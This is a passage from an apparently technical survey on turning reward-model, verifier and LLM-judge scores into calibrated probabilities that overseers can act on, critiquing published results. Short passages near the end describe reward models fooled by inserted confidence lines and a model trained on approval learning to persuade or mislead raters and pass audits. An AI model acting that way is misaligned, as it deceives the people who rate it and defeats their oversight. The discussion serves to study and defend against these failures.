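where σ is the logistic function. If A scores 2.0 and B scores −0.2, the difference is 2.2 and the chance is 90%. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the 90% nor the training loss, which is −log σ(r_A − r_B) when the rater chose A. Since the two answers always belong to the same prompt, the added number can even differ from prompt to prompt.

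The logistic of a single score is the chance that a rater prefers that answer to one that scores exactly 0. For A, this is σ(2.0) = 88%. This probability isn't useful because training does not determine how good an answer with a score of 0 is. Adding 10 to every score would raise A's result to more than 99.99%.

More detailed comparisons don't solve this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on ratings of how strongly people prefer one answer to another, but the models' predictions still depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

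The 90% for a pair is also a forecast and can be wrong. If raters prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 9 to 1 each, the Bradley–Terry model implies odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%, for A over C. But real raters might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, and C to A because C is shorter. *WildReward* (2026) used half of a benchmark to fit a logistic map from score differences to the chance of picking the better of two answers. The map had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.8% on the other half, which is a good result but covers only choices between two answers.

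Even an accurate forecast of preferences may be a poor measure of quality. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model called ArmoRM on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. It scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. The team then added a line to each answer giving a random confidence rating, from 7 to 10 out of 10 for the worse answer and from 0 to 3 for the better one. With these ratings added, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in 59% of pairs. A second model made this error in 36% of pairs, up from 25%. The team reduced the problem by retraining reward models to score high confidence above low confidence only on good answers. They call the result a "calibrated" reward model, but its scores still aren't probabilities.

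If someone has checked individual answers, a logistic map fitted to those labels can supply the missing zero point through its constant b. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted one with 100 labelled answers for the reward model whose raw scores gave 0.90 where 47% of answers were right. The fitted probabilities had a Brier score of 0.217, compared with about 0.249 for a constant forecast of 47%. Fitting corrected the scale, but the scores still contained only modest information about which answers were correct.

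### Comparing an answer with a reference set

Without checked answers, an engineer can report an answer's chance of beating a fixed set of other answers to the same prompt. If the reference answers have scores r₁ to r_k, the average chance is

W = (1/k) Σ σ(r − r_j).

Suppose a candidate scores 2 and three reference answers score 0, 1 and 3. The candidate's chances of beating them are 88%, 73% and 27%, which average 63%. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the average unchanged.

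If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters in the training data, a similar rater would prefer the candidate to a randomly chosen one of the three references about 63% of the time. This isn't the chance that the candidate is correct. If all three references are wrong, a neatly written wrong answer could easily get 63% or more.

The percentage also depends heavily on the references. If the engineer replaces the one that scores 3 with one that scores −1, the candidate's 63% becomes 85%, so she has to state which model wrote the references, with what settings and when. Three references are too few to estimate the chance of beating that model's answers in general. The standard error is about 18 percentage points, and with 100 references and the same spread it would be about 3.

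*InfAlign* uses a related number, an answer's rank among a reference model's answers to the same prompt. The candidate scores higher than two of the three references, so its rank is 67%. The rank depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the 63% is accurate only if the differences between scores are also the right size. Doubling all the scores would raise the 63% to 66% and leave the rank at 67%. But an overseer can't learn from a rank how often a rater would agree with the order.

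A win rate against references is most useful for comparing models, such as checking whether a new coding assistant writes better explanations than last year's. It doesn't help much with a single bug fix, because the engineer wants to know whether the fix works, and a fix can be better than an old assistant's and still not work.

### Probabilities over grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, and the method takes the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next word and rescales them to add up to 1. The chance that A gets a higher grade than B is then

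P(A > B) = Σ p_A(s) × P(B's grade is below s),

with the sum running over the nine grades. Suppose A has a 20% chance of a 6 and an 80% chance of an 8, while B has a 50% chance each of a 5 and a 7. A beats B with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 90%. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this method, in which every answer's quality follows a bell-like curve of the same shape.

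An overseer can learn more from the probabilities of the nine grades than from the average grade. An answer with a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 9 has the same average as an answer certain to get a 5, but the overseer would want to check the first answer before using it.

Training on pairs doesn't give the grades a fixed meaning, because the objective always rewards moving the preferred answer towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even if both are excellent. A second stage of training therefore uses answers that annotators have labelled good, normal or bad, and shifts their probabilities towards grades 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively.

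On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, the expected calibration error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on pairs and 5.2% after training with the quality labels. The test compared the probabilities with quality labels that GPT-4o and humans had verified, not with observed outcomes, so a 70% chance of "good" is a forecast of a reviewer's label. The paper's best model reached 67% accuracy on a separate benchmark with checkable answers, but the paper reports no calibration error there, so it is still an open question whether a 70% chance of "good" is a reliable guide to correctness.

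### Correct steps and correct answers

Developers can give scores a fixed zero point by training on checked answers instead of preferences, which don't set one. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Training them with log loss fixes the scale, so a score of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of being correct.

Step verifiers usually learn from a label for each step. Lambert notes that these labels show whether a step is correct, which isn't necessarily the same as whether the solution is on the right path. A model can write three correct steps and then be unable to continue, or it can make a mistake and correct it later.

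An experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor shows how much the chance that a step is correct can differ from the chance of a right final answer. They took 800 failed solutions to hard maths problems and had their evaluator find the first wrong step in each. For each solution, a small language model then restarted four times from just before that step and four times from just after it. It reached the right answer in 13% of attempts from before the step and 7% from after it. If the evaluator correctly identified the first wrong step, all the steps before it were correct, yet the model usually failed from there. A verifier that gave those earlier steps a 95% chance of being correct could be perfectly calibrated for steps, but an overseer who read the 95% as the chance of a right answer would greatly overestimate that chance.

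### Retraining a verifier to predict success

Park and colleagues calibrate step verifiers for the final answer. If q is the question and x₁ to x_t are the steps so far, their success probability for a particular language model is

p = P(the language model eventually reaches the correct answer | q, x₁, …, x_t).

To estimate p, the team had the model write eight solutions to each of 500 questions from the MATH training set. The same model then wrote eight new endings from every step of every solution. If three of the eight endings were correct, the estimate for that step was 3/8.

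Eight endings are too few to distinguish most very hard cases from hopeless ones. Even if each ending has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time.

The team retrained the verifier's output layer to give the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability and, according to the appendix, slightly adjusted every fourth layer of the network. They repeated this for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested the results on MATH500 and on the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The ECE in the table measures the gap between the share of correct endings and the verifier's score before retraining, or its 50% quantile afterwards.

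| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 9.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 8.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 7.8% |
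| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 14.1% |

The ECE fell in all twelve comparisons, but only slightly for the two ordinary Qwen models on MATH500. The drops on AIME were much larger, even though the retraining used no AIME problems.

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning did worse, particularly on AIME, though the paper shows this only in charts. These methods worked reasonably well for weak models such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the verifier overestimated almost everywhere.

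### How much of the improvement is real

The AIME results are less impressive when compared with a constant forecast of zero. The ECE of that forecast equals the average success rate, which should be close to the model's accuracy in the last column of the table. For Llama-3.1-8B, this would be about 0.027, better than the retrained verifier's 0.078. The constant forecast would also do slightly better for Qwen-2.5-7B and about equally well for Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and R1-Llama-8B. The retrained verifier is clearly better only for R1-Qwen-7B, with an ECE of 0.069 against about 0.141.

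This comparison puts the verifier at something of a disadvantage, because it had no information that AIME problems were nearly impossible for these models. It was trained on easier questions and still gave low probabilities on harder ones, which is useful to an overseer. But a low ECE doesn't show that the verifier can distinguish the AIME problems a model will solve from those it won't.

Park and colleagues also report the average calibration error (ACE), which counts every bin equally, however few cases it contains. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, retraining lowered the verifier's ACE only from 0.458 to 0.399, although its ECE after retraining was just 0.078. The gap between the two measures suggests that the verifier's many low probabilities were about right, but its rare high ones, which an overseer is most likely to act on, were far off.

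On MATH500, retraining made the ACE worse for two models, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. However, the ACE and ECE reported for MATH500 before retraining are identical to four decimal places for all six models. This is unlikely for two differently weighted averages, so one of the columns may contain a mistake.

Using the 50% quantile as a probability can also mislead overseers. Suppose three half-finished solutions look alike to the verifier and have success rates of 0%, 0% and 60%. The median is 0%, but 20% of attempts from these solutions succeed. An overseer who wants to know how often such solutions succeed needs the mean, so the developers should also train the verifier to output it.

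Calibration also had little to do with how well a verifier picked answers. ReasonEval, another verifier in the study, was fairly well calibrated before any retraining. But when it chose one of 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B to each MATH500 problem, only 63% of its choices were correct, compared with 76% for solutions picked at random. The main verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was worse calibrated before retraining, but 86% of its choices were correct.

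### How many attempts to make

Park and colleagues use the success probability to decide how many solutions a model should write. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a chance of at least C that one of them succeeds, this must be no more than 1 − C, so

N ≥ log(1 − C)/log(1 − p).

For a 99% chance that at least one attempt is correct, the model needs 7 attempts at p = 0.5 (the formula gives 6.6), 44 at p = 0.1 (the formula gives 43.7) and 459 at p = 0.01. A person or a program still has to identify the correct answer among the attempts.

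An overconfident verifier makes the model stop too early. If the verifier predicts a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 10%, the rule allows two attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is only 19%.

A correct average isn't enough either. Suppose that among problems that look alike, half have a 20% chance of being solved per attempt and the other half have none. The average is 10%, so the rule allows 44 attempts. These almost always solve the first half and never solve the second, so the overall success rate is 50% instead of 99%. This is why the team used the 10% quantile, which should lie below the true chance in about nine cases out of ten. With C = 0.99 and a lower bound that holds 90% of the time, their theorem guarantees a success rate of 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. The guarantee also requires a perfect way of choosing the right answer, no limit on the number of attempts,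 and new problems from the same source as the calibration problems, a condition AIME doesn't meet.

The team limited the model to 64 attempts per problem. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B used 31% of these on average and got 85.7% of the problems right, compared with 86.4% when it always made 64 attempts. With the original verifier's scores, the rule allowed only about one attempt per problem, and accuracy was 75.7%, no better than without any selection.

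The rule saved few attempts on AIME, where the models used 91 to 100% of them. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy was 18% with the rule and 27% with all 64 attempts, while Qwen-2.5-7B's was 19% with the rule and 12% without. These differences are probably mostly noise, since they are large and go in opposite directions even though the number of attempts barely changed, and there are only 60 problems.

The rule also allots the most attempts to the problems the model is least likely to solve. Llama-3.2-1B made all 64 attempts on every AIME problem and solved under 2% of them. An overseer could use the same low probability to stop the model or pass the problem to a stronger model, which Park and colleagues mention as an alternative.

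### Later studies

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) comes closest to a replication, but it isn't independent, because Greenewald also worked on the earlier paper and both papers use the same calibration data. It uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another, to learn all the quantiles at once. This ensures that a higher quantile never falls below a lower one, which can happen when a verifier learns each quantile separately.

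For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.770 before calibration, 0.433 with quantile regression and 0.423 with their own method. The earlier paper reported 0.508 before calibration and 0.069 after, for the same language model and verifier. Part of the difference after calibration may come from the simpler quantile regression that Ma and colleagues used, a single layer on top of an unchanged verifier. That can't explain the difference of 0.26 before calibration, which their paper doesn't address. So far, only one team has reported the drop to 0.069.

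To compare the two methods, they used the mean of the predicted distribution for optimal transport but the median for quantile regression, which puts quantile regression at a disadvantage if success rates are skewed. Their MATH500 figures also include questions from the training data.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) supports the finding that simple maps from scores to probabilities aren't enough. Its verifier was trained on 80% of VisualPRM400K, a dataset of reasoning about images, and the other 20% was used for calibration, with 16 endings per case. The paper's method, which combines several reward models with a second network, did better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. The paper reports that expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.187 to 0.126, so the probabilities were still off by almost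 13 percentage points on average.

Some evidence suggests that a reward can stay calibrated during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a map from their evaluator's scores to probabilities, using maths answers from four language models, then used the probabilities as the reward for training a fifth. Over 100 training steps, the average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers, and the gap didn't grow. This is encouraging, but it comes from one short run by the evaluator's own developers.

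The same map helped only a little on code. On 1,024 finished answers to programming tasks, it lowered the ECE from 0.162 to 0.142, while a new map fitted to 100 labelled programming answers lowered it to 0.090. Park and colleagues left code and agents to future work, and none of the later studies tested estimates of the chance of success partway through writing a program or carrying out a task.

This calibration method would be harder to use for agents because it relies on repeated endings. A maths solution with 20 steps needs 8 × 20 × 8 = 1,280 endings per question, or 640,000 for 500 questions. If an agent took ten minutes for each ending, the total would be about 12 years of computing time on one machine. The engineer would also have to restore every file, database and web page before each attempt, which is impossible once the agent has sent an email or paid a bill. She could use far fewer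 starting points and run them in a simulated environment, but the probabilities would then describe success in the simulation.

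## LLM judges when human ratings stand in for the outcome

A program can check a maths answer or run the tests on a code fix, but often no later event shows how good a summary, a piece of advice or an essay was. Developers therefore collect human ratings and treat those as the outcome. People take minutes over each rating, so developers also use LLM judges, language models that grade outputs or choose between them in seconds. An engineer can use the usual methods to fit a map from a judge's scores to human ratings. But ratings differ from person to person, so she first has to decide whose rating the probability refers to.

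### A rater, a panel or the truth

Suppose an editor has two summaries of the same report, A and B, and 60% of potential raters would prefer A. If the probability refers to one rater drawn at random, the right figure for A is 60%. If it refers to the majority verdict of five independent raters, it is the chance that at least three of them choose A:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.68.

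For a panel of 101 raters, the chance is about 98%. A larger panel's verdict is easier to predict, even though raters are just as divided.

The editor may instead want to know which summary is more accurate, but neither 60% nor 68% measures accuracy. Raters might prefer A because it reads well, even if only B gets an important date right.

Converting a 60% chance that one rater prefers A into a 68% chance that a five-person panel does also works only when the 60% describes a single pair. Suppose a map gives 60% to a whole group of pairs. In half of them 90% of raters prefer A, and in the other half only 30% do. The map is perfectly calibrated for a random rater, but five-person panels would choose A in 58% of these pairs, not 68%. To forecast panel verdicts, the engineer needs either to know how raters divide on each pair or to fit a separate map to those verdicts.

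### Training on votes instead of verdicts

Many training sets record only the majority verdict for each pair. If 80% of raters prefer A, a panel of five chooses A 94% of the time, so a judge trained on these verdicts with a proper scoring rule learns to state 94%. This is correct for the panel but 14 points too high for an overseer who wants to know what share of raters would agree. With larger panels, the stated probability approaches 100%, and the overseer can no longer tell that one rater in five disagrees.

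*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to state how votes split between two answers. One method used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and taught the judge to state the split directly. The other used 50,000 prompts with one vote each and rewarded the judge with 1 − (p − y)², where p is the judge's stated probability that the second answer is better and y is 1 if the vote went to that answer and 0 if not. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so the judge can learn the split without seeing two votes on the same pair.

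In this experiment, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, played randomly chosen personas and cast the votes in place of human raters. The table shows results for two judges on 1,000 new prompts with ten votes each.

| Judge and method | Squared error against vote share | ECE | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B, stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 79% |
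| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained on single votes | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.178 | 0.210 | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, stated after reasoning | 0.157 | 0.169 | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on single votes | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |

Training on single votes also beat training on vote shares, probably because the judge was trained on ten times as many prompts for the same number of votes. With Gemma, temperature scaling and asking the model for a probability after it had reasoned about the answers both gave a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the paper's methods. This contradicts the paper's claim that its methods outperform the alternatives on every measure.

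For an editor looking at one pair, the squared error matters more than the ECE. A squared error of 0.076 means Gemma typically missed the vote share by about 28 percentage points. Chance variation in ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of that error, which still leaves a typical miss of 23 points. So a judge that is calibrated to within 9 points on average can still be far off about how divided people are on a particular pair.

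Training also reduced position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Qwen's verdict was the same in both orders for 50% of pairs when it was prompted to state a probability, and for 90% after training on single votes. An engineer who can't retrain a judge can run it with the answers in both orders and average the two probabilities. A large gap between them is a reason to distrust the average.

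The one test against human ratings used 1,000 pairs, each rated by three annotators. The trained Gemma agreed with the majority on 73% of pairs, and GPT-4 agreed on 66%. The test compared only verdicts, so it is still unknown whether the trained judge's probabilities match how people's ratings split.

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to reproduce the share of annotators who gave each rating. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) has the same goal but adjusts the judge's internal activations instead of its weights. It describes methods for matching the full distribution of ratings as underdeveloped compared with methods for matching the average or majority rating.

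### Reward models that disagree as people do

A single reward model ranks answer A above answer B or B above A, so if developers use only its ranking, a 60–40 split in people's preferences looks unanimous. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose using several weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the total weight of the models that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. For example, a set with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 represents a 60–40 split when the two lighter models favour A and the heaviest favours B.

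A small set of reward models can be enough even for a large population. If k equally weighted models copied the preferences of k raters drawn at random, the share of models preferring one response in a pair would have variance p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all raters who prefer it. This variance is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the average squared gap between the two shares should be at most 0.01, a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this form. They also prove that if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in every case. Their practical method therefore adds one reward model at a time and trains each on the remaining error.

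In their experiments, these sets came closer to the observed splits than any single ranking could. A single ranking is a weak baseline because it predicts unanimous agreement on every pair, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model already predicts a split from the difference between two scores. The advantage of the set is that each model in it represents a consistent point of view, so developers can train a separate language model on each.

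An overseer shouldn't assume that the individual models represent real groups of people. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so nobody can tell from the splits which population produced them. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to match the splits.

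### Asking a judge for its own probabilities

Most people who use a judge can't retrain it, but they can get a probability from it in two simple ways. They can read the probabilities it assigns to the words "A" and "B" when it gives its verdict, or they can ask it how likely A is to be better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared the two methods on 490 pairs of answers, sorted into five bins of equal width.

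| Bin | Average stated probability | A won | Average token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight each bin equally, and Landesberg doesn't report how many pairs each bin contains. If the pairs were spread evenly, each bin would have 98, and the standard error of a win rate would be about 5 points. The 23-point gap at a stated 69% would then be too large to attribute to chance, but some of the smaller gaps might not be.

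The average gap of 0.27 for token probabilities counts each bin equally, and it would probably be higher if it counted each pair equally. Landesberg notes that most of these probabilities were below 20% or above 80%, and the gaps in those two bins are 0.29 and 0.37.

The comparison is also limited because a "win" here means that A had a higher stored reference score, and Landesberg doesn't show that these scores came from human votes. It also used raw token probabilities. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, stated probabilities also had a lower ECE than raw token probabilities, but after temperature scaling, the token probabilities had the lower ECE. Li and colleagues also asked the judge 30 times and counted its verdicts, a method that makes a judge seem certain if it makes the same mistake every time. This gave Gemma an ECE of 0.137, no better than its token probabilities.

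Stated probabilities are therefore the better starting point when nobody has rated any outputs, but they still need a map to outcome probabilities. Based on the table, an overseer who sees a stated probability of about 70% should expect A to win roughly half the time.

### Choosing among several answers

Landesberg's main experiment tested whether a judge could pick the best of four answers. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. But picking the highest-scored answer gained only 21% as much over a random pick as always picking the best answer would have. For example, if the four answers were worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick would average 0.74, and 21% of the possible gain would raise that to only 0.78.

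The overall correlation made the judge look better than its picks did because some prompts lead to poor answers from every model. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores, and the judge could detect many of them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

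A calibration map can't fix this, because it doesn't improve the ranking. When Landesberg fitted isotonic maps for five judges, the correlation across all answers rose by about 23% on average, but the gain from picking among answers hardly changed. So an editor could have well-calibrated probabilities for summaries of different reports and still get little help in choosing among four summaries of the same report.

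In one test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare answers directly raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%, though 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Comparing all four answers with one another did worse than scoring them separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and for GPT-5 on 40. A stronger judge is a more promising remedy. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible gain with separate scores, compared with 19% for Llama-3.3-70B.

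### Correcting scores with a small set of ratings

If a judge is too strict or too lenient, an engineer can correct it with a few hundred outputs that people have also rated. The simplest correction is a straight line. For a judge's score j, it predicts that the human rating is

y = α + βj + error,

where the error has standard deviation σ. A Bayesian version starts from the assumption that the judge is roughly right (α near 0 and β near 1) and lets the ratings change it. If β turns out close to 0, the judge's scores carry almost no information about the ratings, and the engineer should replace the judge or its instructions.

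*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared this line with a flow model, a small neural network that can bend the scale in any smooth way.

| Rated outputs | Average error, line | Average error, flow | Mismatch in distribution, line | Mismatch in distribution, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.320 | 0.037 | 0.026 |

Morandi recommends the line for 50 to 100 ratings and the flow for 1,000 or more. The case for the line at 100 ratings is weak, because it matched the distribution better than the flow on a single random split of the data. Over 50 splits, the line's average mismatch was 0.060, about the same as the flow's 0.058, which Morandi measured only once.

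The experiment also contained no human ratings. The target was GPT-4's scores, and Morandi generated the biased judge's scores from them with a formula that included a bend. A straight line cannot fit that bend, so the flow was bound to outperform it with enough data. A spline or an isotonic map could also fit the bend, but Morandi tested neither. The finding most likely to generalize is that a straight-line fit improves little after about 100 ratings.

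Quantile matching works differently. It gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human ratings:

corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)),

where F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human rating at the same position. Suppose the judge gives 30% of outputs a 5, 50% a 4 and 20% a 3, while people give 30% a 4, 50% a 3 and 20% a 2. The method then lowers every score by one point.

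*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of correcting LLM judges' scores on five datasets of human ratings. Quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the median error from about 0.77 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale and raised the share of scores that equalled the human rating from about 42% to 55%. Using 200 ratings worked about as well as using the full set. No correction worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own grading instructions, so it may be unwise to fit a single correction to different tasks.

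A quantile-matched score doesn't predict how people would rate a particular output. In the example above, quantile matching would turn a 5 into a 4 even if the judge had scored at random, in which case the outputs scored 5 would have an average human rating of 3.1, the same as all the others. Isotonic regression avoids this mistake because it predicts the average human rating at each score. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, it equalled the human rating 57% of the time, slightly more often than quantile matching, but its corrected scores were bunched too closely around the middle. Quantile matching is better for a dashboard that shows the spread of quality over thousands of outputs, and isotonic regression is better for an editor assessing a single summary.

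### One output or a thousand

None of these corrected scores is a probability yet. Morandi's line, fitted to 100 ratings, had α = 1.10, β = 0.86 and σ = 0.48. A judge's score of 3 then becomes

1.10 + 0.86 × 3 = 3.68.

For a single output, the rating should fall between about 2.7 and 4.6 in 95% of cases. If the errors are normally distributed, the rating has a 25% chance of being at least 4. An overseer can act on that figure more easily than on 3.68, because it refers to a definite event and shows how uncertain the forecast is.

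With 1,000 outputs, the individual errors largely cancel, and their contribution to the error of the average falls to about 0.015 points. The line has an error of roughly 0.05 points because it is based on only 100 human ratings. All the outputs share this error, so it doesn't cancel, and only more human ratings can reduce it. The corrected average is still much more accurate than any single corrected score.

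Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use such averages to compare whole systems. They fit a map from cheap judge scores to expensive reference labels on a small sample, apply it to the judge scores for all outputs, and include the map's own error in the confidence interval. In a test with 4,961 prompts and five systems, and with labels for 5% of the data, the method ordered pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at one fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time. Intervals from raw judge scores never contained it, because averaging many biased scores gives a narrow interval around the wrong value.

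*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) comes closer to what an overseer needs for a single output, because it fits a statistical model that turns a judge's rating into a probability for each possible human rating. The model can also include features of the output, such as its length, to test where judges and people differ.

*SCOPE* (2026) accepts an LLM judge's verdict on a comparison only when its confidence is high enough, and keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a limit the user chooses. The limit applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, so with a limit of 10%, some can still have a 30% chance of being wrong if enough of the others are nearly certain to be right.

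### When people approve of a wrong answer

The main objection to using ratings as the outcome is that raters can be wrong. If they like fluent summaries and overlook the errors in them, a perfectly calibrated map will accurately predict their mistaken judgement. Training can make this worse, because a language model rewarded for approval may learn to persuade raters instead of informing them. Approval then does rise, and new ratings repeat the raters' mistake, so a monthly comparison with them won't reveal the problem the way new test runs would reveal bad code.

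Some recent evidence suggests that scores based on approval can diverge from correctness. Leng and colleagues, for example, misled reward models by adding confidence ratings to the answers. Li and colleagues trained a Gemma judge on simulated votes, and it agreed with the majority of those votes on 87% of prompts. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct, its accuracy was 47% overall and 36% for coding. That test combines verdicts from both orders of the answers, so guessing wouldn't be expected to score 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that learning preferences did no harm on objective tasks, but they don't report the model's accuracy before training.

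Landesberg also tested judge scores on 512 maths problems with known answers, and picking answers by score achieved 30% of the possible gain. In all these cases, a model's scores did not track the truth. None of the studies compared human approval with correctness on the same answers, so they don't show how often people themselves are misled.

One remedy is expert adjudication, in which the engineer gives experts enough time to check a random sample of outputs against the source documents. Suppose the experts check 200 summaries with a forecast approval of about 90% and find serious factual errors in 30. The editor should then see two figures: 90% for approval, and 85% for freedom from serious errors, with a standard error of 2.5 points on the second. If the experts catch only four in five of the faulty summaries, the true share of faulty summaries is about 19%, not 15%.

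Narrower questions also help, because people can check the answers more reliably. A rater asked "Is this a good summary?" may react to the style, but can answer "Does the report contain this claim?" by looking it up. The engineer still has to combine the answers. If a summary makes ten claims, each with a 98% chance of being supported, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are supported is only 82%. Some qualities, such as whether advice is wise, can't be broken down into claims that anyone can look up.

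To measure how much approval is worth as evidence, the engineer can plant errors. She takes summaries that experts have verified, inserts a factual mistake into copies of them, and shows the two versions to different raters. Suppose raters approve 80% of the correct versions and 60% of the faulty ones. If 90% of all summaries are correct to begin with, the chance that an approved one is correct is

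(0.9 × 0.8)/(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.92.

Approval raised the probability by only two points. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, since raters may spot crude errors and miss subtle ones.

The map also needs an audit whenever the system producing the outputs changes. Landesberg and Narayan label a small sample from each new system and test whether the map's average error is still zero. In their experiment, a deliberately adversarial system failed this test, and the method reported no average for it. But if the reference labels come from the same hurried raters as before, a system that has learned to mislead those raters will pass the audit.

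## Outcomes that are delayed, partly seen or changed by the score

An engineer predicting a real event, such as a server crash or a loan repayment, doesn't need ratings as a substitute for it. But her records may show the event for only some cases, only after somebody has intervened, or months too late. Some harms are too rare to appear in her records.

### Outcomes seen only for released work

Suppose an evaluator gives 100 outputs the same score. Overseers release 50 and withhold the rest, and 40 of the released outputs succeed, so the recorded success rate is 80%. The true rate for this score is 40% if all the withheld outputs would have failed, and 90% if they would all have succeeded. Every rate in between fits the records equally well. Collecting more records this way doesn't narrow the range, because its width equals the share of outputs that overseers withhold.

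Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Their standard example is bail, because a court must release a defendant to find out whether he returns. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a student advising a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans that its officers had approved. He could check whether the borrower had defaulted when the model rejected one of those loans, but he had no repayment record to check when it approved a loan that an officer had refused.

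D'Amour's article explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing such a model with the people it might replace. In the simplest case, the uncertainty about which is better is proportional to the share of applications that the officers refused and the model would approve, so the records are least informative about a model meant to widen access to credit. A randomised trial of two groups of officers with different rules reduces this uncertainty, because each group approves some loans that the other would refuse.

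The engineer can also narrow the range with assumptions. The observed 80% would be right if overseers released outputs at random, but they usually try to release the better ones, often for reasons nobody records. If she assumes withheld outputs would succeed no more often than released ones, the range becomes 40% to 80%. If she also assumes they would succeed at least half as often, it becomes 60% to 80%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for measures of a model's performance. The approach lets anyone who doubts an assumption see how much it narrows the range.

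A common alternative is to give more weight to released cases that resemble the withheld ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections like this often fail even when the records contain every relevant fact. If overseers never release fixes to the payment code, for example, there are no payment fixes to give more weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. This could fill some gaps, but if the experts share a mistaken belief, the map will learn it too.

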